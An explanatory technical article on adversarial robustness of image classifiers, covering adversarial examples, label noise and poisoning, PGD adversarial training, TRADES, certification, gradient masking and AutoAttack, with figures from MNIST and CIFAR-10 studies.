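# Adversarial training and adversarial error: how corrupted training data affects robustness to small input perturbations

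## Background: small perturbations and corrupted training data

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Neural-network image classifiers mostly lack this robustness. A network can label almost every ordinary photograph correctly and still mislabel an altered copy that a person could not tell from the original. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on images that already contain such changes. This helps considerably but falls well short of solving the problem. Related work looks for part of the cause in the training data, where some labels are wrong and an attacker may have altered some of the images.

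### Classifiers, loss and test error

A classifier takes an input x, here an image represented as a list of numbers, and returns one of k classes. A neural network's output depends on its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers. A loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when it is near zero.

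Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small. At each step, gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent, the version generally used, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

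Training error is the share of training examples that the finished network misclassifies. Test error, the number people care about, is the share it misclassifies among examples not used in training. Robustness researchers call test error on unaltered images "standard error", which is unrelated to the standard error of a statistical estimate.

Most of the experiments use two small collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, explain that half of the digits came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, and that no writer appears in both the training and the test set. Classifying these digits is now easy. Test error in their table of historical results ranges from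 12% for a linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks. CIFAR-10 is harder. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

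An adversarial example is a natural-looking input made by changing a real one slightly, with the change chosen so that the model gives the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The network classifies the original as a panda and the altered copy as something else, though the two look identical to the human eye.

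Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that small perturbations can make deep networks misclassify images, and they named the perturbed images adversarial examples. They produced one for every image they tried in every network they studied. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a single gradient step is often enough to find one.

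Early experiments showed that the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. One of their MNIST networks had 0% training error and 1.64% test error. On a scale where black and white are one unit apart, changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel (about 15 of the 255 grey levels) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

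Comparing attacks and defences requires a fixed limit on how much the adversary may change an input. A perturbation is a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, and a norm measures its size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l-2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest norm the perturbation may have. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, sets the budget for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l-2 norm.

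Computers usually store each pixel value as an integer from 0 to 255, and a network usually receives that value divided by 255. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows every value to move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and the other 3,071 values of the image may all change at the same time. Some papers leave out the division and write the same budget as epsilon = 8. The l-2 budget of 0.5 limits the overall length of the perturbation, so the adversary can change some values more than others. It allows a change of a little over two steps in every value, or about 127 steps in a single value. A perturbation that changes every value by eight steps has an l-2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l-2 budget.

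Goodfellow and colleagues explained how tiny changes to many pixels can add up. A linear classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by epsilon and lowers every value that has a negative weight by epsilon, the score shifts by epsilon times m times n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, while the l-infinity size of the perturbation stays at epsilon. For a CIFAR-10 image with epsilon at 8/255, the shift is about 96 times m, whereas changing one pixel value of average weight from 0 to 1 would shift the score by only m. They argued, against earlier guesses that blamed overfitting, that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them.

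Whether such a change is too small to notice depends on the dataset and the budget. In the panda picture, each value changed by about 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The CIFAR-10 budget is larger, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticised it as unrealistically strong because even simple detection algorithms picked out nearly all of the altered images. On MNIST, the common budget of 0.3 amounts to 76 grey levels, which anyone can see, although the digits stay legible because the originals are almost pure black and white. Croce and colleagues require only that the correct label stay the same within the budget, which is a weaker condition than invisibility but enough to make a changed answer a mistake.

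Networks without any defence lose almost all their accuracy under attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way to 99.2% test accuracy, which fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack with epsilon at 0.3. The RobustBench ranking for l-2 perturbations of CIFAR-10 images includes an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

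### Ways in which training data goes wrong

An adversary perturbs a model's inputs after training, when the model is in use. Corruption of the training data happens earlier and may not involve an adversary.

The simplest case is uniform label noise, in which each label is wrong with probability eta, independently of the image. With two classes, this means flipping each label with probability eta. With more classes, conventions differ, so the same stated noise level can mean different fractions of wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random from all classes, including the correct one. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, one draw in ten restores the correct label, so a corruption level of 40% leaves 36% of the labels wrong.

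People who label images make mistakes of another kind. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets, then showed each flagged example to five paid workers. For CIFAR-10, the algorithm flagged 275 images and the workers confirmed 54 as errors, or 0.54% of the test set. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST and 5.85% for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. These test-set rates are lower bounds, because no one checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found several wrong labels in the training sets of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they gave examples and no comparable rate.

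Human labelling errors are mostly systematic, so uniform noise models them imperfectly. Annotators are more likely to label a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player, for example. When mistakes are random and not too frequent, the correct label is still the most common one among similar images, but a mistake that annotators make consistently can become more common than the correct label. Theorems and experiments still tend to use uniform noise because it is easy to generate and reason about.

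Data poisoning is corruption that an adversary chooses in order to harm the trained model. The adversary may flip the labels of the examples where a wrong label does the most harm. For a given number of flips, the worst choice is at least as damaging as a random one, so results about random noise are a poor guide to how much harm poisoning can do. The adversary may instead alter the training images and leave their labels correct. This is harder to catch, because a person who checks each image against its label will find that they match. The alterations can be barely visible, like adversarial perturbations, but they are made before training.

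Some poisoning attacks aim to create a backdoor. The attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a yellow square in one corner, usually with a label of the attacker's choice, and the network learns to return that label whenever the square appears. The network works normally on images without the square, so an ordinary test does not reveal the backdoor. A general loss of robustness, by contrast, needs no trigger planted in advance. For a large share of ordinary test images, some small change leads to a wrong answer. The change differs from image to image, and anyone able to search for it can use it. A network can have a backdoor without making more errors under small perturbations if the trigger is too conspicuous to fit within the perturbation budget.

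### Interpolation and benign overfitting

The effect of a wrong label on a network depends on whether the network fits it. A model interpolates its training data when it reproduces every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, so that f(x_i) = y_i for every example i. Large networks can do this even when the labels are random. Zhang and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on these labels and 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The networks could also fit images of pure noise.

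Part of the reason is the size of the networks. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can assign any labels to n examples of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is 103,072 parameters, and their small Inception network had about 1.65 million.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this result is hard to reconcile with the textbook account of learning. On that account, a model does well on new data because it can express only fairly simple rules, so its training error on random labels should have been high. The training error was in fact close to zero, and the same networks had low test error when trained on the true labels. An inability to memorise therefore does not explain why they do well on real data.

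*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) defines benign overfitting by three conditions: the trained predictor fits the training data perfectly, no predictor of its kind could be perfectly accurate on the underlying distribution, and the trained predictor still comes close to the best possible accuracy. Writers on robustness often use the term more loosely, for a network that has fitted noisy data with little or no increase in its standard error.

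Fitting noisy labels exactly is not always harmless. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again reached zero training error, but test error rose steadily with the level of corruption, towards the 90% of random guessing. The theory of benign overfitting also applies only under restrictive conditions. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) studied the shortest weight vector that fits noisy data exactly. They showed that it can predict almost optimally only if the directions that are unimportant for prediction far outnumber the training examples, because the noise can then spread thinly over directions that hardly affect a typical new input. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* adds that even in linear regression the effect generally disappears when the true relationship is not linear. *Benign Overfitting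 and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) still described benign overfitting as far less well understood in classification than in regression, even for linear models.

"Benign" refers only to standard error. A network can fit a wrong label by giving the wrong answer only in a small region around the mislabelled image. Test images seldom land in that region by chance, so standard error hardly changes. But an adversary can push any test image within epsilon of the region into it. Sanyal and colleagues identified the fitting of wrong labels as one cause of adversarial vulnerability for this reason.

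Mislabelled training data can hardly be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. Szegedy and colleagues split MNIST into two halves and found that many adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half also fooled a network trained on the other. Random labelling mistakes would fall in different places in the two halves, so they could not easily produce errors that both networks share. Sanyal and colleagues also found that removing wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust. Determining how much of the vulnerability comes from bad data therefore requires theorems and experiments that track standard and adversarial error in the same model, to establish whether corruption that barely changes standard error can greatly raise adversarial error.

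## Adversarial risk and adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images, which includes no penalty for misclassifying an image that differs from one of them by a few grey levels. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the largest loss an adversary can produce within the perturbation budget. This gives robust training a precise objective, whose value also measures how robust the trained network is.

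### The saddle-point problem

Let theta stand for the network's parameters, L(theta, x, y) for its loss on an image x with label y, and delta for a perturbation whose norm is at most epsilon. The adversarial risk is the expected value of the worst loss within the budget, and the aim is to find the parameters that make it smallest:

minimise over theta: E[ max over ‖delta‖ ≤ epsilon of L(theta, x + delta, y) ]

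Here E is the average over the labelled images that the network might be given. If epsilon is zero, no perturbation is allowed and the objective becomes the ordinary one. Mathematicians call the general problem a saddle-point or min-max problem, because one search lowers a quantity that another raises. Mądry and colleagues traced the form back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

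The inner maximization over delta attacks a given network, and the outer minimization over theta trains the network against that attack. Because the adversary chooses delta for a particular theta, the definition assumes that the adversary has full knowledge of the network. Nobody can compute the average over all possible images, so training uses the average over N training examples. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that the inner problem splits into N separate searches because perturbing one image does not affect the loss at another.

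A small adversarial risk guarantees that few images have a successful perturbation. With the cross-entropy loss, a network that misclassifies an image assigns the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The adversarial error therefore cannot exceed the adversarial risk divided by 0.69. An adversarial risk of 0.07 would limit the adversarial error to about 10%. This guarantee requires the true maximum loss over the allowed perturbations, and an attack that stops at a lower loss makes the network look safer than it is.

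### The linear case

For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact solution. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and that the classifier answers with the sign of the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right. As in the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the worst l-infinity perturbation moves every pixel value by the full epsilon, which reduces the margin to

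y(w·x + b) − epsilon · ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the l-1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

For an image of CIFAR-10 size and 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01, the l-1 norm of w is 30.72, so an adversary with epsilon at 8/255 lowers the margin by about 0.96. If every pixel value instead moves by 8/255 at random, up or down with equal probability, most of the effects cancel. The standard deviation of the resulting shift is epsilon times the Euclidean length of w, or about 0.017. The adversary's shift is larger by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072. An image with a margin of 0.5 is therefore safe from almost any random noise of this size, but the adversary can cause it to be misclassified. An adversary with the usual l-2 budget of 0.5 would lower the same margin by 0.5 times the Euclidean length of w, or about 0.28.

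Goodfellow and colleagues used the exact solution to train a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, on worst-case perturbations of its inputs. The loss on each example becomes log(1 + exp(epsilon‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), so training doesn't require a search for the perturbation. This resembles the common practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, but the epsilon term is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the margin is large. An ordinary penalty applies however confident the classifier is.

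"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports whether random noise could replace the adversary during training. An ordinarily trained neural network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial MNIST images made with epsilon at 0.25. The error was 86.2% after training on images with a random plus or minus epsilon added to each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise spread evenly between those limits. Training the same kind of network on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%. Noise probably did so little because, as the linear calculation suggests, a random perturbation hardly ever points in a direction that matters to the network.

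### Projected gradient descent

A deep network has no such formula, so attackers search with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of size epsilon in the direction of the gradient's sign. It finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier but only approximates it for a network whose loss is nonlinear within the perturbation budget.

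Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = P( x_t + alpha · sign(∇ₓ L(theta, x_t, y)) )

In this formula, x_t is the image after t steps, alpha is the step size, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and P is the projection that returns the image to the allowed set. With an l-infinity budget, P resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two grey levels each and a budget of eight grey levels. A red value of 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128, and its random starting point might be 125. If the loss rises with the red value, the first step takes it to 127 and the second to 129, which P resets to 128.

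PGD climbs to a local maximum, where no small change raises the loss further, but a higher maximum may exist elsewhere within the budget. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, so the runs had found many distinct maxima of nearly equal height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher ones, but accepted that isolated higher maxima might exist that such methods could not reach.

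Their own evaluation gives some reason for caution. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had an accuracy of 93.2% under a single run of 40 PGD steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps, where an image counted as a failure if any run succeeded. Two maxima can have similar losses even when the network gives different answers at them.

### The training loop and Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training alternates between the two problems:

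1. Draw a random batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Take a fixed number of PGD steps on each image, leaving the network's parameters alone.
4. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the perturbed images with respect to the parameters.
5. Move the parameters a short way in the opposite direction.
6. Return to the first step and make new perturbations against the updated network.

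Seven PGD steps require seven gradient computations in addition to the one that updates the parameters, so each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Step 4 treats the perturbations as constants, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this. Here g(theta, delta) is the loss on one image, and phi(theta) is its maximum over the allowed perturbations. The theorem requires the allowed set to be compact, which a norm limit ensures, and the gradient of g with respect to theta to exist everywhere and vary continuously with both theta and delta. If a single perturbation delta* attains the maximum, the gradient of phi equals the gradient of g with respect to theta at delta*. Intuitively, a tiny change in theta moves the worst perturbation only slightly, and near a maximum a slight move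 hardly affects the loss.

Deep networks don't strictly meet these conditions. Common components such as the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, have kinks where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues considered this unimportant in practice because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD only approximates the maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that a poor approximation can produce a misleading gradient, and notes that people usually stop the inner search early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, but reports that adversarial training works well in practice, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

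The theorem is also weaker when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues claimed as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step of any size raises that loss.

Training on only one of several equally harmful perturbations can raise the worst-case loss. Consider a toy case with two parameters, u and v, both currently zero. Suppose that the loss on an image is c + 3u + v under perturbation A and c − u + v under perturbation B, where c is a constant. Both losses currently equal c. A training step that uses only A moves the parameters to u = −3t and v = −t for some small t > 0. The loss under A falls by 10t, but the loss under B rises by 2t, so the worst-case loss also rises by 2t. Lowering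 v alone would have reduced both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) states more generally that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to another version of the same input.

This objection has some force, because the restart experiments did reveal separate maxima with nearly equal losses. The practical damage appears limited, though, since the loss on adversarial training images fell steadily in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues. Latorre and colleagues proposed combining several adversarial examples to find a better direction, and on CIFAR-10 this improved robustness faster early in training. They acknowledged that PGD training still performed better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, two standard components, and that current theory could not explain why.

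Other criticisms concern the game between attacker and trainer. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that if the two sides take turns making their best possible replies, the process may never settle, even for a linear classifier. They also proved that the game has a unique stable solution, which is robust, so the failure comes from the alternation. Their theorem concerns complete best replies, whereas the usual training loop changes the parameters only a little between attacks. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, objected to the zero-sum form, in which the attacker maximises the quantity that the trainer minimises.

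### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues compared ordinary training with training on FGSM images and on PGD images for two networks on CIFAR-10. The wide network had layers ten times as wide as the narrow one. The table gives their accuracies with epsilon set to 8 grey levels.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
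| Narrow | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Networks trained against FGSM did better on FGSM images than on unaltered ones but failed completely under PGD. The one-step attack generates so few kinds of perturbation that a network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust to others. Training against PGD gave partial protection and reduced the wide network's standard accuracy by about eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory. Later models have reached much higher robust accuracy, and researchers now rely on stronger tests such as AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

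On MNIST, with epsilon at 0.3, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tested. This success came partly from the dataset. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so comparing them with a threshold removes most small perturbations. The network's first layer did little more than this, using only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The same method does not work on colour photographs. Even on MNIST it was not enough on its own. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, the network misclassified every test image under a PGD attack.

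They also found that robustness requires a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. A simple boundary may separate a set of points but cut through the small boxes that surround them, so a robust classifier may need a more complicated boundary. On MNIST they started with a very small convolutional network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits under ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10 the gain from size was smaller. The wide PGD-trained network beat the narrow one by 7.9 percentage points on unaltered images and by 2.1 points under 20-step PGD.

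### Three definitions of adversarial error

Cross-entropy is convenient for training, but people usually report a count of mistakes. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this loss, the worst-case loss within the budget is 1 exactly when some allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer, so adversarial risk equals adversarial error. Sanyal and colleagues define the adversarial error of a classifier f as the probability, for a random image x with label y, that some z within epsilon of x has f(z) ≠ y. It is never lower than the standard error, because z may be x itself.

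This definition compares the classifier's answer on the perturbed image with the label of the original. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls it "corrupted instance" and identifies two alternatives in the literature. The "error region" definition compares the answer with the true label of the perturbed image, which may differ from the original label if the perturbation changes what the image shows. The "prediction change" definition compares the answer with the classifier's answer on the original image and ignores the true label.

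A one-dimensional example shows how they differ. Let x be a brightness between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and let the true label be "bright" when x is at least 0.5. A classifier labels x "bright" only when x is at least 0.6, so its standard error is 10%. The adversary may change x by up to 0.05.

| Which answers count as errors | Faulty classifier (threshold 0.6) | Perfect classifier (threshold 0.5) |
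|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the original label | 15% (x from 0.50 to 0.65) | 10% (x from 0.45 to 0.55) |
| Answers that differ from the perturbed input's true label | 20% (x from 0.45 to 0.65) | 0% |
| Answers that differ from the classifier's earlier answer | 10% (x from 0.55 to 0.65) | 10% (x from 0.45 to 0.55) |

At x = 0.52, the faulty classifier wrongly answers "dark", and no change within the allowed range alters that answer. The prediction-change definition does not count this input as an error, but the other two do. At x = 0.47, the answer "dark" is correct, but the adversary can raise x to 0.51, where the true label is "bright" and the classifier still answers "dark". Only the error-region definition counts this case. Two of the definitions assign even the perfect classifier an adversarial error of 10%, because its answer changes when the true label does.

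The gap can be much larger. Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of random bits where the label is positive only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule requires five bits and the classifier has learned to require those five and 95 others. By their formulas, an adversary must flip an average of about 50 bits to change the classifier's answer, but an average of at most six to produce a mistake. The adversary only has to set the five relevant bits to 1, which makes the true label positive while the classifier still answers negative.

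The definitions based on the original label and on the perturbed image's true label agree whenever no allowed perturbation changes the true label, which is the condition RobustBench sets for its budgets. The prediction-change definition also agrees with them if the classifier is right on every unaltered input. Diochnos and colleagues preferred the error-region definition, which uses the perturbed input's true label, because only it guarantees that the perturbed input is misclassified. Experimenters can rarely use it because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, nobody has labelled the perturbed images. The practical choice is to compare the prediction with the original label, as in the saddle-point problem.

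### TRADES and the split between accuracy and stability

A network can give a wrong answer under attack because it already misclassifies the unaltered image, or because it classifies that image correctly but a perturbation within the budget changes its answer. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls the share of images in the second group the boundary error, so adversarial error = standard error + boundary error. The wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard error of 12.7% and a measured adversarial error of 54.2%, so its boundary error was about 41.5%.

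Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the objective:

minimise over theta: E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/lambda) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ epsilon of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities. The standard term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The stability term measures how far the prediction can move within the budget and does not use the label. A larger 1/lambda puts more weight on stability. The inner search is again PGD, but it must start slightly away from the original image, because the two predictions are identical there and the gradient is zero.

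Raising the weight, 1/lambda, improved robustness but lowered standard accuracy. When it rose from 0.1 to 5 for a standard network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD increased from 26.5% to 50.6% and standard accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same change raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. On CIFAR-10 with epsilon at 0.031, the model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% standard and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 84.9% and 56.6% for TRADES with a weight of 6. These figures are from 2019 and were measured with PGD rather than the stronger tests now in use.

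Whether the trade-off is unavoidable depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width epsilon, and the label alternates between strips. The most accurate classifier has a standard error of zero and an adversarial error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% for both. The trade-off arises because a perturbation within the budget can change the true label. Under the error-region definition, the accurate classifier would have no adversarial error. Sanyal and colleagues objected that such cases are unrealistic for images, because people can classify images robustly and the classes appear well separated. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proved that robust self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression if the data contain no noise.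 This method adds unlabelled data to the training set and uses a model's predictions as the labels.

### Where the framework needs correct labels

Danskin's theorem and the PGD step apply whether or not the training labels are correct, but the saddle-point objective describes a robust classifier only if each label y is correct for x and for every image within epsilon of x. A suitable choice of epsilon ensures that these nearby images have the same correct label as x, but whether y is that label depends on how the training data was labelled.

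Suppose that a training image of a cat is labelled "dog". Ordinary training teaches the network to predict "dog" at that one image, while adversarial training teaches it to predict "dog" throughout the surrounding region, which may include correctly labelled cats. PGD perturbs the image to raise the loss measured against "dog", which moves the network's prediction towards "cat", and the parameter update then moves it back towards "dog". A network may be unable to fit the wrong label across the whole region, and Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks left some mislabelled training images unfitted.

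In TRADES, the wrong label affects the loss only through the standard term. The stability term trains the network to make the same prediction for perturbed images as it currently makes for the original. If the network still predicts "cat" for a cat image mislabelled "dog", the stability term protects the correct prediction, but once the standard term has made the network predict "dog", the stability term spreads that error across the whole region within the perturbation budget.

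## How robust error is measured and compared with standard test error

Measuring standard error takes one prediction per test image, but measuring adversarial error exactly would take a prediction at every point within epsilon of each image. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so one image can have as many as 17^3,072 altered copies. Nobody can check them all, so researchers use attacks to find a lower bound on adversarial error and proofs to find an upper bound.

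### Attacks and certificates

An attack proves that a network is not robust at an image if it finds a perturbation within the budget that makes the answer wrong, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might succeed. The share of images on which an attack succeeds, plus the share that the network gets wrong without any attack, is therefore a lower bound on adversarial error. Published robust accuracies are upper bounds for the same reason, and a stronger attack can only lower them.

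A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. One simple method replaces each pixel value with the interval of values the adversary could give it, then works through the network layer by layer, computing an interval that must contain each internal value. The image is certified if the lowest score in the correct class's interval exceeds the highest score in every other class's interval.

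Failing to certify an image does not show that an attack exists, because the intervals ignore how values move together. Suppose that two internal values a and b are always equal and lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the margin is 0.1 + a − b. The true margin is always 0.1. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest a with the highest b, and gives a worst case of −0.1. Counting every uncertified image as an error therefore gives an upper bound:

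error under attack ≤ adversarial error ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

RobustBench gives both a lower and an upper bound on adversarial error for one small five-layer network in its CIFAR-10 ranking. The network's robust accuracy is 32.64% under attack and its provable robust accuracy is 32.24%, so its adversarial error on the test set is between 67.36% and 67.76%. Its robustness is unknown on only 40 of the 10,000 images. But it classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, the lowest figure in the ranking. The ranking lists no provable figure for the far more accurate networks at the top, so only a lower bound on their error is known.

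Both bounds apply to a particular set of test images. With 10,000 images and an adversarial error near 26%, the random choice of images adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points.

### Gradient masking

A lower bound from a weak attack may be far below the true robust error. PGD follows gradients to find perturbations that cause errors, so it can fail against a network whose gradients don't lead to them, even if many exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls this gradient masking and describes three ways a defence can cause it.

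Shattered gradients arise when a defence contains an operation with no useful slope. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, its output is flat between the jumps, so the gradient there is zero even though a large enough change to the pixel still changes the output. Stochastic gradients arise when the network or a transformation of its input is random, because the gradient for one random draw may not suit the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients are common when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times, since fifty steps that each halve the gradient, for example, leave less than a trillionth of it.

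Masking can also develop unintentionally during training, including FGSM training, as the 2017 results suggested. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained wide CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at an epsilon of 8/255. The networks averaged 84.89% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring how much a network has.

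One way to detect masking is to compare white-box attacks, which use the network's own gradients, with black-box attacks, which use only its outputs or perturbations made for another network. A white-box attacker has more information, so it should do at least as well. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), black-box attacks that succeed where white-box attacks fail are a strong sign of masking. A 2021 RobustBench entry shows something close to this pattern. It adds a neural-ODE block, which solves a differential equation inside the network, to an existing robust network. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried perturbations made for the original network. The original network's robust accuracy is 66.56%, so the block probably added no robustness.

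Passing such checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Researchers had come to treat the absence of five common symptoms of masking as sufficient proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented a counterexample. Its warning applies especially to defences that inject random noise.

### AutoAttack

Someone testing their own defence can easily, and quite innocently, choose a step size or number of steps that suits it. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices, and introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It applies four attacks with the same settings to every model:

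1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
2. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, aimed at particular wrong classes.
3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), also aimed at particular classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help.

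The DLR loss deals with a form of masking that can arise without any special component in the network. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and every other class 0. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the predicted class, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to one that a computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to practically zero. The DLR loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor of ten cancels out. Square Attack covers cases where no gradient is useful.

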